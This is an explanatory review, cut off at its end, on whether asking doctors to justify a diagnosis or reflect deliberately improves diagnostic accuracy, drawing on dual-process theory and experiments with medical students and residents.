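# Justification Prompts and Diagnostic Accuracy: Does Asking People to Explain a Diagnosis Make It More Accurate?

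## What is a justification prompt, and why might it improve a diagnosis?

A justification prompt is an instruction to give reasons for an answer before, while or after giving it. In medicine the answer is usually a diagnosis, and the prompt may be a supervisor's "why do you think so?", a line on an exam paper or a box on an electronic form. Such prompts are easy to add and might help people catch mistakes.

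A doctor often has a diagnosis in mind within moments of meeting a patient. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues describe this as a largely automatic matching of the case with remembered patients or typical pictures of disease in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (2019). The matching usually works. When it fails, only a closer look at the case can correct the error, and a doctor who trusts the first impression may never take one. Accepting a diagnosis early and giving too little thought to later evidence and alternatives is called premature closure. Asking doctors to give reasons for a diagnosis might make them take the closer look, though this may depend a good deal on how the request is worded.

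### One case, three prompts

In an invented case, a 34-year-old man comes to an emergency department with two days of breathlessness and pain in the right side of his chest that gets worse when he breathes in. His temperature is 37.9 °C, his pulse is 115, and a chest X-ray shows a faint shadow at the base of the right lung. He has no cough. The nurse has noted that he flew home from Singapore last week and that his left calf is sore. The doctor sees the fever, chest pain and shadow, and diagnoses pneumonia. The man actually has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lung, in this case from his leg.

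Suppose the form now reads "Explain your diagnosis." The doctor writes that fever, pain on breathing in and a shadow on the X-ray all fit pneumonia. This explanation is true and fully answers the request, but it doesn't mention the calf. This kind of prompt is a bare request, which asks for an explanation without specifying what it should cover.

Suppose the form reads "List the findings for and against your diagnosis." The doctor puts the same three findings in the first column. To fill the second, the doctor has to look for findings that don't fit, such as the missing cough, the fast pulse and the sore calf, which are all in the notes. A fuller version of this exercise is structured reflection, which medical researchers often call deliberate reflection. In this version, the doctor also names alternative diagnoses and weighs the findings for and against each before deciding.

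Or the form might read, "You will have to defend this to a colleague." The doctor doesn't have to write anything or think about anything in particular, but she now expects to answer to someone. She will probably check the calf if she expects the colleague to ask about it, but she may not if she expects the colleague to agree without question. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify a judgement to someone else "accountability".

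All three are justification prompts, so a claim that "explaining helps" means little until one knows the wording.

### Two kinds of thinking

The hope that justification prompts improve diagnosis rests on dual-process theory, which holds that there are two kinds of thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow and effortful. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define the two more narrowly than popular accounts do. Intuitive thinking, or Type 1, runs automatically once triggered and does not need working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they work on it. Reflective thinking, or Type 2, does need working memory, and it lets a person set aside how a case looks and think through what would follow if something else were true. The two types often differ in speed, effort and awareness, but Evans and Stanovich do not treat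 those differences as part of the definition. They have also given up the labels "System 1" and "System 2", because the labels suggest that each type is a single system in the brain.

On their account, people get an intuitive answer by default and may or may not then reflect on it. A common example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but arithmetic shows that it costs five. On this account, a justification prompt is a way of getting people to reflect on their intuitive answer.

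Evans and Stanovich count the belief that intuition causes errors and reflection corrects them among the fallacies about their own theory. Researchers also dispute how much fast thinking contributes to diagnostic errors. Newer versions of the theory give intuition still more credit. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, points out a paradox in older versions. If people start to reflect when their intuitive answer clashes with their reflective one, they must already have reflected to notice the clash.

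De Neys's way out is to let intuition produce both answers. Someone who has worked with fractions for years, or has seen many embolisms, may have practised the right answer until it too comes unbidden. De Neys argues that this is common, partly from experiments in which people answer once in haste and again at leisure. The two intuitions then compete. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty is

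U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths. Deliberation starts when U passes a threshold and stops when U drops back below it. Some made-up numbers for the invented case may help. If pneumonia has a strength of 0.8 and embolism 0.3, U is 0.5, and with a threshold of 0.6 the doctor signs the form and moves on. If embolism had come to mind more forcefully, at 0.6, U would have been 0.8 and she would have stopped to think.

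In *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, a commentary on De Neys's article, Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023) replace this uncertainty signal with confidence. They argue that people monitor how sure they feel and use that to decide how much effort to make and whether to rethink. On either account, the worrying case is a doctor who is wrong but sure, because she has no internal signal to think again. A justification prompt gives her an external reason to reconsider her diagnosis.

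However, a prompt to deliberate can lead people either to defend their first answer or to replace it. In *What makes us think?*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) split reasoning into three stages. Several intuitions arise, the person notices or fails to notice a conflict between them, and a person who has noticed then deliberates in one of two ways. They either rationalize, building a case for the first answer without seriously considering its rival, or decouple, holding the first answer back so that another can replace it. The paper's example is a man picked at random from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors, who is well spoken and lives in an expensive suburb. His description suggests a doctor, but the makeup of the group suggests a nurse. Someone can think about this for quite a while and still answer "doctor", now with reasons to support it. The physician who explained her pneumonia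 diagnosis did much the same. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* includes justifying an answer among the ordinary functions of deliberation, alongside controlling responses, generating them and regulation.

Not everyone accepts that there are two kinds of thinking. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) defend the view that quick and considered decisions both rely on one process, which is finding the most coherent interpretation of the evidence. Deliberation would then mostly serve to check and adjust the information used in that process. This matters less for justification prompts than it might seem, but it shifts the focus from how hard the doctor thinks to what information she considers.

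### How a prompt could work

There are at least six ways in which giving reasons could improve a diagnosis, and they lead to different expectations about when it will.

The simplest explanation is that a justification prompt makes doctors spend more time on the case. Writing three sentences takes about another minute, and that extra minute may account for the whole improvement. If so, a comparison group that spends the same extra minute with the notes open, but writes nothing, should improve just as much.

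Writing reasons might instead make the doctor go back to the evidence and notice the sore calf. Costa Filho and colleagues expect a similar effect from structured reflection, because physicians who return to a case can recognise relevant findings they missed the first time. If prompts work this way, they should help most in long cases with an easily overlooked detail, and help little when the doctor answers from memory.

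People also fail to use some of what they know. An embolism can cause a mild fever and a shadow on an X-ray. A doctor who learned this years ago might remember it while explaining why those findings point to pneumonia, without rereading the notes. Prompting should help in this way only if the person already knows the relevant fact but hasn't used it, so it shouldn't help a student who never learned it.

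A prompt may also help when the attempt to explain fails. De Neys describes a reasoner who looks for a justification for the favoured answer and does not find one. The answer loses strength, uncertainty rises and the reasoner thinks for longer. In the made-up example, a doctor who cannot explain a pulse of 115 might lower the strength of pneumonia from 0.8 to 0.6, which raises U from 0.5 to 0.7, above the threshold. If prompts work by exposing such gaps, confidence should fall before the diagnosis changes, and it should fall more for wrong diagnoses than for right ones. This mechanism is weak when a wrong diagnosis has plenty of support, as pneumonia does here, because a doctor who stops after three good reasons will not notice any gap.

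A doctor who never thinks of embolism cannot diagnose it, so the main obstacle to accuracy may be failing to consider other diagnoses. If so, the useful part of any prompt is the request for alternatives. Asking "What else could this be?" should work nearly as well as a long written procedure, even without a request for reasons, and asking only for reasons should work rather badly.

Finally, people may be more careful when they expect to answer for their decisions. If so, a doctor's diagnosis should improve once she learns that someone will question her, even if she writes nothing, provided she has not yet made up her mind. The effect should disappear if she believes nobody will read what she writes. Accountability also carries a risk, because a doctor may try to satisfy a colleague by saying what the colleague already thinks.

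Several of these mechanisms could operate at once. Simply asking a doctor to justify a diagnosis guarantees only that they spend extra time on it, and not much extra time if they write quickly.

### Where prompts differ

The mechanisms that can operate depend on when the prompt comes, what the person must write, who will read it, and whether the person must name alternatives. The table compares the three prompts from the invented case with the procedure that Costa Filho and colleagues gave to medical students diagnosing pictures of skin lesions.

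| Prompt | When it comes | What the person must write | Who will read it | Must name alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain your diagnosis" | After the diagnosis | Any reasons | Not stated | No |
| "List what speaks for and against it" | After a first diagnosis | Findings on both sides | Not stated | No |
| "You will have to defend this to a colleague" | Before or after the diagnosis | Nothing | No reader, but a colleague will listen | No |
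| Costa Filho and colleagues | After a 30-second first diagnosis, before the final one | Visual features for and against each diagnosis | The researchers | Yes, two |

The timing of reflection could make a large difference in a real consultation, because a doctor who stops to reflect halfway can still gather more information, such as by asking about the calf, while at the end she can only reconsider what she already has. *Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients*, an experiment with simulated cases, had one group reflect halfway through each case, after five minutes, and another at the end, right before the final diagnosis.

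People can also feel answerable without being asked for reasons. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, participants read a statement about responsibility before they saw any of the ten cases, and then gave diagnoses and confidence ratings. The statement comes close to isolating one part of the warning about a colleague, the feeling of being answerable, though it is not quite a justification prompt.

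Most justification prompts combine several elements. The skin-lesion procedure differs from a bare request in what the student must write and also requires alternative diagnoses, so if it improved accuracy, that would not show that explaining itself helped.

### How experiments keep score

Diagnostic accuracy is the share of cases that a person diagnoses correctly, judged against a confirmed diagnosis. Costa Filho and colleagues had two experts mark each answer 1 or 0 without knowing which group the student was in, then converted the marks to a percentage. Other researchers give partial credit. In the virtual-patient experiment, learners picked one diagnosis per case from a menu of 180 and earned 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for anything else. Partial credit distinguishes near misses from other wrong answers, but a group's average can then rise without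 any more fully correct diagnoses.

Studies usually measure confidence with a rating; the skin-lesion students rated theirs from 1 to 10 for each diagnosis. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Costa Filho and colleagues measured it by subtracting percentage accuracy from percentage confidence and dividing by 100. A student who is right half the time and 70 per cent confident scores +0.20, which indicates overconfidence; a negative score indicates underconfidence. Because the index compares averages, a student who is too sure of the wrong answers and not sure enough of the right ones can still score zero.

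To compare results across experiments, researchers often report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose a prompted group averages 55 per cent and an unprompted group averages 50. If the standard deviation is 10 points, d is 0.5, which researchers usually call medium. If it is 25 points, d is 0.2, which they call small.

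People may change their diagnosis on a second look even without a prompt, so a study needs a control group that does everything except respond to the prompt. Costa Filho and colleagues had their control students spend three and a half minutes finding medical terms in a word puzzle, as long as the others spent reflecting, before diagnosing the same picture again. The reflecting students still spent more time thinking about the lesion, so a difference between the groups could come from the steps of the procedure or just from more attention to the case.

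People in a control group may also reason carefully without being prompted. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* raises this possibility about its own control group, whose members were meant to diagnose on first impressions. Novices may rely on analysis more than experts do, so a student's "first impression" may already come from the careful reasoning that the prompt was meant to produce.

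## Do diagnostic errors come from fast, intuitive thinking?

A justification prompt can only correct an error that further thought would catch. Some researchers think most diagnostic errors are of this kind, made when a doctor recognises a familiar pattern that happens to be wrong and never checks it. Others think most errors occur because doctors don't know enough about the disease or can't recall what they know, in which case thinking harder with the same knowledge changes little. After some twenty years of debate, researchers have shown fairly well that both kinds of error occur, but they have much weaker evidence about how often each occurs in ordinary practice.

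### How a first impression becomes an error

*A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning* (Croskerry, 2009) presents the first view as a flow chart. Croskerry, a professor of emergency medicine, was writing about diagnostic error. Autopsies contradicted the diagnosis made before death in 20 to 40 per cent of cases, and the rate of misdiagnosis they revealed had barely changed in a century.

The chart begins with the patient's symptoms and signs. If the doctor recognises the picture, she diagnoses it intuitively. If she doesn't recognise it, or finds it ambiguous, she works through the possibilities reflectively. A headache all over the head, for instance, could be migraine, muscle tension, meningitis or bleeding around the brain. With practice, doctors can diagnose intuitively what they once had to reason through. A medical student can't identify the first shingles rash she sees, but after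 seeing enough of them she diagnoses shingles by reflex.

Either kind of thinking can then override the other. Suppose a doctor glances at a rash and thinks of shingles, then notices that it crosses the midline of the body, which shingles doesn't usually do. On reflection, she can reject her first impression and reassess, which Croskerry calls a rational override. Conversely, a doctor may know a sound rule for estimating the chance of a pulmonary embolism but ignore it at the bedside in favour of a hunch.

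On this account, an error usually happens when the first impression is wrong and the override fails. First impressions go wrong when a patient has an unusual form of a disease or when one disease looks like another. Croskerry cites a large study of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, in which errors were ten times as common among patients who had no chest pain. Biases (systematic tendencies to misjudge in a particular direction), the doctor's feelings about the patient, or a crowded waiting room can distort the impression further. The override fails because the doctor is tired, distracted or unwilling to make the effort. In the invented case of the man back from Singapore, the sore calf should trigger an override but doesn't.

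Croskerry's summary table rates errors as relatively common in intuitive thinking and rare in reflective thinking, which is close to the belief that Evans and Stanovich later listed as a fallacy. In the text, however, Croskerry warns that medical reasoning doesn't divide neatly in two and that doctors may move back and forth between the types, and concedes that researchers had done little to establish what part biases play in real clinical decisions. The model therefore explains how an error could arise, but not how many errors arise that way.

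### Looking for causes after the event

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, studied 100 real cases of diagnostic error involving internists, who are specialists in adult medicine. The cases came from voluntary reports, hospital quality reviews, and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety involved injury, and 33 patients died. For each case, the researchers read the records, interviewed the clinicians where they could, and noted every factor that seemed to have contributed to the error.

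They judged seven of the errors to be nobody's fault. In the other 93, they counted 548 contributing factors, nearly six per case. Organisational problems such as poor communication and inefficient procedures contributed to 65 per cent of errors, and problems in the clinician's thinking contributed to 74 per cent. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

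These figures seem to support Croskerry's account, but premature closure is hard to count because the description fits almost any doctor who settles on a wrong diagnosis. It also fits a doctor who correctly recognises shingles and moves on to the next patient, but a collection of errors excludes her case. Without a comparison group of correct diagnoses, nobody can tell whether stopping early makes an error more likely or is simply how doctors finish a case.

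Knowing the outcome can also change how many biases a reviewer finds in a doctor's reasoning. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of a doctor working through a case and to identify the biases in each from a list. Half of the accounts had an ending that implied a correct diagnosis, and half had one that implied an error. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present. The measure of agreement for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, which is practically none.

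If knowing about an error roughly doubles the number of biases a reviewer finds, the 74 per cent is probably too high, and the ranking of causes within it is even less reliable. The internists in the 2005 cases may still have been biased.

Reviewers of old records also rarely know what the doctor was thinking. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* (Braun, Zwaan and colleagues, 2017) had more direct evidence of the students' reasoning. In the study, 88 students in Munich diagnosed eight simulated patients with breathlessness and wrote down, after each one, why they had chosen their diagnosis. Software recorded which test results each student had opened. The students got 304 of 704 diagnoses wrong. Using categories adapted from Graber and colleagues, the researchers attributed 24 per cent of these errors to inadequate skills, such as misreading an X-ray, 16 per cent to inadequate knowledge,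 and only 10 per cent to premature closure.

One student noted that the patient's blood contained acid-resistant rods but couldn't remember which microbe stains that way, and so diagnosed only "an infection". The patient had tuberculosis. If the student had written that diagnosis in a hospital chart, a later reviewer might easily have called it premature closure. Braun and colleagues suspect that the 2005 analysis missed gaps in knowledge in a similar way. However, students know less than practising internists, and the researchers also suggest that premature closure becomes more prominent with experience, as other kinds of error become rarer.

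There is also some evidence that biases occur in slow, analytical thinking as well as in fast thinking. Abdulmohdi (2026), in *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, recorded 23 final-year nursing students as they thought aloud while caring for a simulated patient who was getting worse, and identified 166 instances of bias across both analytical reasoning and automatic responses. That fits poorly with a model in which reflection mostly corrects intuitive errors. But Abdulmohdi didn't record whether the students' decisions were correct, so some of these "biases" may have led to good care.

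### A misleading detail, early or late

An experiment avoids the problem of hindsight because the researcher decides in advance which detail will mislead. In medicine, such a detail is called a salient distracting finding, a striking feature of a case that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used such details to test how they lead to errors.

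Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases. Two internists had written the cases based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Each case had three versions: one with no distracting finding, one with a distracting finding at the beginning, and one with it at the end. Every student saw each case only once, with four cases in each version.

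In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in the upper abdomen. He had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago. He also has a long history of heavy drinking, an irregular liver and swollen ankles. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis. The researchers counted a diagnosis of "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error caused by the distracting finding, his history of prostate cancer.

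The students read the history, the physical examination and the laboratory results on three separate screens, and the computer timed each one. The researchers divided the times by the number of words to compare cases of different lengths. If a misleading detail makes students settle on a diagnosis early, they should read the rest faster. If it brings two conflicting diagnoses to mind, they should slow down, as De Neys's account of competing intuitions would suggest.

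| | No distracting finding | Finding at the beginning | Finding at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Mean score for errors that matched the finding | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reading time (seconds per word) | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |

Accuracy fell significantly in both conditions with a distracting finding, and errors that matched the finding more than doubled. Only the early finding shortened reading time significantly, by about eight seconds out of 74 for a 150-word case. The students read the history, physical examination and laboratory results faster, but the difference for the laboratory results was not significant.

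This is better evidence for premature closure than a reviewer's label, because the researchers measured behaviour while the students were still working. It also counts against the idea that an early distracting finding makes students weigh competing diagnoses at length. But the late finding produced almost as many matching errors without significantly changing reading time. By then the students had little left to skim, so a shortcut in reading can hardly explain those errors. Where students did read faster, they may have hurried because they had already settled on the wrong diagnosis, so making them read for eight more seconds wouldn't necessarily have changed their minds.

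The students were asked to imagine a busy emergency room and to work as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy. They were also told that the first impression is often correct. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have exaggerated the effect. They also acknowledge that the students may have kept reading mainly to confirm their first idea, which is a somewhat different fault from ceasing to consider others.

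On cases without a distracting finding, the students averaged 0.27 out of a possible 1, so they lost 0.73. They lost a further 0.16 when a distracting finding appeared early in the case. Most of the lost marks must therefore have had some other cause, and for fourth-year students a lack of knowledge is the most likely one. Al Essa and colleagues also stress knowledge as a protection against bias.

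The drop also can't show how often real patients mislead doctors, because the researchers chose cases that had produced bias in earlier experiments.

### Quick diagnoses are often right

Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012), in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, found that faster diagnoses were considerably more likely to be right, the opposite of what we would expect if haste caused most errors. They timed 75 Canadian medical graduates, who had just sat a licensing exam, on 25 written cases. The correlation between time and accuracy was −0.54, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. The pattern held for 23 of the 25 cases when each was analyzed separately, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the graduates' exam scores.

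The difficulty of the cases could produce a result like this by itself. Suppose a doctor spends 40 seconds on each easy case and gets 90 per cent of them right, and spends 100 seconds on each hard case and gets 30 per cent right. Her fast diagnoses will be much more accurate than her slow ones, even if another 30 seconds on each hard case would have improved her score. Sherbino and colleagues compared different people on the same case, which controls for the difficulty that everyone shares but not for the difficulty that depends on the person. A graduate who has seen a disease several times may find a case easy when a classmate with equal exam marks finds it hard. In 19 of the 25 cases, experience with the particular diagnosis was associated with greater accuracy.

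Another possibility is that fast people are better diagnosticians. To rule this out, in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) compared each person's times for correct and wrong diagnoses. They gave eight cases to 117 internal medicine residents, who are qualified doctors training in that specialty. After adjusting for case length, they found that residents reached their correct diagnoses about 14 seconds sooner than their wrong ones (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 4 to 24 seconds).

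The residents also rated the cases they got right as less complex, which again points to difficulty. Staal and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the whole gap, because the residents were poor judges of their own accuracy. That argument isn't very convincing, since a doctor can slow down over a hard case without knowing whether her final answer is right. The researchers also tried to induce availability bias by first showing the residents similar cases with other diagnoses, but this had no significant effect.

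For justification prompts, the more useful evidence comes from experiments that changed how long doctors spent on each case. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) gave second-year residents in Canada 20 cases on a computer. In 2010 they told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and in 2011 they told another 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group averaged 89 seconds per case and the quick group 69, but their accuracy was 45.0 and 44.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, wrong diagnoses took about 17 seconds longer than right ones.

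The researchers compared residents from different years instead of assigning them to groups at random, so a weaker intake in 2011 could have hidden some benefit. It would have had to cancel that benefit almost exactly, though. The vague instruction is a more serious limitation for judging justification prompts. Residents told to be careful, thorough and reflective could comply by reading the case twice and thinking of the same disease both times, without giving a reason or looking for findings that didn't fit.

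Other experiments on time have given mixed results. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes one in which researchers made some of 42 physicians feel that they were falling behind, and those physicians worked faster and made more errors. The review contrasts this with an experiment on 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors, in which instructions to work fast did no comparable harm. Telling people that they are behind may make them anxious as well as rushed. It is also quite possible that both findings reflect the effect of time itself, if doctors make more errors when they have less time than they need but gain nothing from extra time.

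Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, varied both time pressure and wording. Their 39 emergency physicians read a case of pulmonary embolism, some of them with a 62-second countdown on the screen. The countdown had no significant effect on whether they listed embolism among their three most likely diagnoses, but with so few people the experiment could have missed quite a large effect. One version of the case opened with the recent surgery and used textbook terms such as "hemoptysis", while the other scattered the same facts through the text and wrote "blood-tinged sputum". Among physicians who listed embolism, those who read the first version were significantly more likely to rank it first. Responding to striking details helped these physicians because the details pointed to the right disease, whereas it had misled the students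 in the United Arab Emirates.

Correct diagnoses sometimes take longer than wrong ones. In *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, Waechter, Kusnoor and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,400 simulated cases completed by 1,066 first- and second-year medical students. The students spent an average of 9.0 minutes on the history in cases they diagnosed correctly and 6.2 minutes in cases they got wrong. They worked in their own time, and their teachers encouraged them to use textbooks, search the internet and work in groups. Extra minutes could therefore bring in facts they hadn't known, whereas the Canadian graduates had only the written case and their own memories. Harder-working students may also have both taken longer and learned more, so this comparison doesn't prove that the extra time improved accuracy.

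### What this means for a prompt

In *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, Schmidt and Mamede (2020) say that intuitive thinking produces the possible diagnoses and reflective thinking then checks them. They recount studies from the 1970s in which both experienced doctors and students thought of a few diagnoses early and then looked for evidence to confirm or reject them, but the experienced doctors had better ideas to test. On this evidence, much of the difference between good and poor diagnosticians lies in which diagnoses they think of, which depends on knowledge, and checking can only partly make up for a poor set of candidates.

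A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute comparably to diagnostic failure. It is hard to be more precise at present, because inadequate knowledge was uncommon in the internists' errors but, together with inadequate skills, accounted for 40 per cent of the Munich students' errors. The evidence does rule out the simple version of the first view, in which fast thinking causes nearly all errors and slowing down would prevent them. A narrower version is still possible, because some errors do begin with a striking detail that nobody questions, and the doctor may well know enough to correct them.

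The two accounts lead to different expectations about justification prompts. If Croskerry is right about the main source of error, a prompt works by getting doctors to override an intuition they would otherwise follow. It should help most when a case contains a striking but misleading detail, and help tired or distracted doctors more than rested ones. Asking early should work better than asking at the end. A bare request should also help somewhat, because it gets the doctor to reflect, but the half-point difference in Norman and colleagues' experiment makes that seem doubtful.

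If diagnostic errors come mainly from missing or unused knowledge, a prompt's wording should matter more than how much effort it asks for. A prompt might change the diagnosis if it reminds the doctor of a fact she neglected, but probably not if it only asks her to think carefully, because she can spend the time going over the reasons she already has. Prompts should then also help with ordinary hard cases, including those with no misleading detail, as long as the doctor has relevant knowledge she hasn't used.

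Whichever account is correct, most first impressions are right. Doctors can't be relied on to say when they are about to make a mistake. Staal and colleagues asked their residents whether they would have liked to consult other resources, and the residents said yes for 68 per cent of the cases they had got wrong and 59 per cent of those they had got right, a difference that wasn't significant. A prompt will therefore have to appear on many cases that need no correction. Suppose that doctors diagnose 80 cases out of 100 correctly at first. A prompt that corrects a quarter of the 20 errors adds five correct diagnoses, but if it also leads doctors to abandon one in every 16 correct diagnoses, there is no net gain.

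## Does weighing the findings for and against a diagnosis correct mistakes?

When Norman and colleagues told Canadian residents to be careful, thorough and reflective, the residents took longer than those told to hurry but did no better. They were not told how to use the extra time, whereas structured reflection gives doctors a fixed series of tasks. In several experiments, doctors who worked through these tasks diagnosed more of the difficult cases correctly. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from weighing the findings, because the doctors also spent longer on each case and often had a second attempt.

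### From a theory of reflection to a list of steps

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, education researchers in Rotterdam, developed the version known as deliberate reflection. In *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* (2023), they trace the idea to the philosopher John Dewey and to Donald Schön, who wrote about how professionals think at work.

Dewey, writing in 1933, described reflection as "active, persistent and careful consideration" of a belief, including the grounds for it and what would follow from it. Schön applied the idea to professional practice fifty years later. In his account, professionals handle routine problems largely by intuition until something doesn't fit, such as a physical examination that disagrees with a doctor's first diagnosis. A reflective doctor then suspends judgement, compares what the diagnosis predicts with what she has found, and uses the discrepancies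 to think of other explanations.

Both writers describe reflection as beginning with doubt, so a doctor who is wrong but sure may never reflect. Structured reflection doesn't depend on doubt, because everyone who gets the instructions has to look for discrepancies.

To find out what reflection in medicine involves, Mamede and Schmidt interviewed experienced physicians, turned their descriptions into a questionnaire and gave it to a large group of doctors. The answers fell into five clusters. Two were attitudes (tolerance of uncertainty and willingness to examine one's own thinking). The other three were activities: looking for alternative explanations, working out which signs and symptoms each would produce, and checking those predictions against the patient. Mamede and Schmidt built the procedure from these three activities, probably because an instruction to make a list is easier to follow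 than an instruction to be open-minded.

### The steps on one patient

The published example is a 48-year-old man who comes to an emergency department after a sudden attack of coughing, breathlessness and chest tightness while climbing the stairs. He has had two similar attacks in the past month, both during physical work, and each passed after a few hours' rest. Between attacks he feels well. He smoked 30 cigarettes a day for about 20 years and gave up three years ago. He has no history of allergy, and his father died of a heart attack at 60. The doctor hears wheezing in both lungs, but the chest X-ray is clear. His blood oxygen is low during the attack and normal afterwards.

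A fourth-year medical student read the case and wrote down asthma as the diagnosis. The student then made three lists: findings that supported asthma, findings against it, and findings that should have been present with asthma but were missing. Next, the student had to suppose that asthma was wrong, name alternative diagnoses and make the same three lists for each. The student named chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways that usually comes from smoking, and pulmonary embolism. The last step was to rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

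| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Chest tightness, breathlessness, cough, wheezing, attacks after exercise, symptoms that go away, low blood oxygen | Age at onset, no history of allergy, no family history of asthma | Use of extra muscles to breathe, prolonged breathing out | 1 |
| COPD | Attacks after exercise, onset in middle age, long history of smoking, breathlessness, wheezing, low blood oxygen | Breathlessness and cough that come and go | Phlegm, constant cough, acidic blood from poor breathing, faint breath sounds | 3 |
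| Pulmonary embolism | Breathlessness, wheezing, chest tightness, heart tracing, smoking | Chest pain that isn't sharp on breathing in, normal breathing rate, normal neck veins, clear X-ray | Fast breathing, coughing up blood, risk factors for a clot in the leg | 2 |

Breathlessness and wheezing support all three diagnoses, so they can't help the student choose among them. Someone who only explained why the man has asthma would probably cite both and feel reassured. His attacks come and go, which is more useful because it supports asthma and counts against COPD.

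The list of missing findings may be the hardest to make. The student can read about the wheezing in the notes, but to notice that the man isn't coughing up phlegm, the student has to know that COPD usually causes it.

The procedure doesn't specify how much each finding should count. The man's breathing rate appears twice under embolism, once as a normal rate and once as the absence of fast breathing, although these are the same fact. The procedure also doesn't supply alternative diagnoses. The man's chest tightens when he exerts himself and his father died of a heart attack, but the student never listed heart disease. The student still ranked asthma first. Mamede and Schmidt use the exercise to illustrate the method, and one student's table isn't enough to show whether the method improves accuracy.

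Mamede and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, describe experiments that support naming a possible diagnosis before checking the findings. Students who listed the features of a heart tracing before naming a diagnosis were no more accurate than students who went by resemblance to tracings they had seen. Students who named a diagnosis first and then checked it against a list of features did better than either group. The experimenters suggested that people who list features without a diagnosis in mind pick up too many that point to a wrong diagnosis.

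### Simple and complex cases

In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) gave 42 internal medicine residents in northeastern Brazil 16 cases, some simple and others complex and unusual. Each resident diagnosed some cases of each kind by quick recognition and others by reflection.

Reflection made no significant difference to accuracy across all the cases combined. It improved accuracy on the complex cases but had no effect on the simple ones. The test of whether the effect depended on complexity gave F(1, 41) = 4.48 (p ≈ 0.04). If complexity made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about four times in a hundred. On its own, the experiment is therefore fairly modest evidence.

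A later experiment with residents showed the same pattern. In their 2017 review, Mamede and Schmidt reported a gain of close to 40 per cent or more on complex cases in the two experiments. This is presumably a relative gain, such as a rise from 30 to 42 correct diagnoses in 100.

Residents did not benefit from the lists on simple cases because they already diagnosed nearly all of these cases correctly. Doctors who filled in the lists for every patient would therefore usually gain nothing.

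### When a recent case misleads

Other experiments tried to mislead doctors, then tested whether reflection corrected the resulting mistakes. Several used availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes easily to mind. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede and her colleagues studied 36 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam, half in their first year of training and half in their second.

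The residents first judged whether the diagnoses given for six cases were correct. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier cases but had different diagnoses. Finally, they diagnosed those four again, this time using structured reflection.

| Mean score out of 4 | Other cases, quick diagnosis | Look-alike cases, quick diagnosis | Look-alike cases, after reflection |
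|---|---|---|---|
| Second-year residents | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |
| First-year residents | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |

The second-year residents behaved as the researchers expected. They did worse on the look-alikes, where they gave the earlier diagnosis about twice as often as they did without the earlier exposure, and reflection recovered three quarters of the lost score. The first-year residents, however, did better on the look-alikes than on the other cases, so they had no apparent bias to correct, but their score also rose when they reflected. At least some of the improvement therefore probably came from something other than undoing the bias.

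Reading about a disease in a newspaper or on a web page might mislead a doctor in the same way as recently seeing a patient with it. *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014) tested this with 38 internal medicine residents. Each read the Wikipedia entry on either Legionnaires' disease or Q fever, two infections that can cause pneumonia. Six hours later, in what seemed to be a separate study, the residents diagnosed eight cases. Two looked like the disease they had read about, two looked like the other disease, and four were included to disguise the study's purpose.

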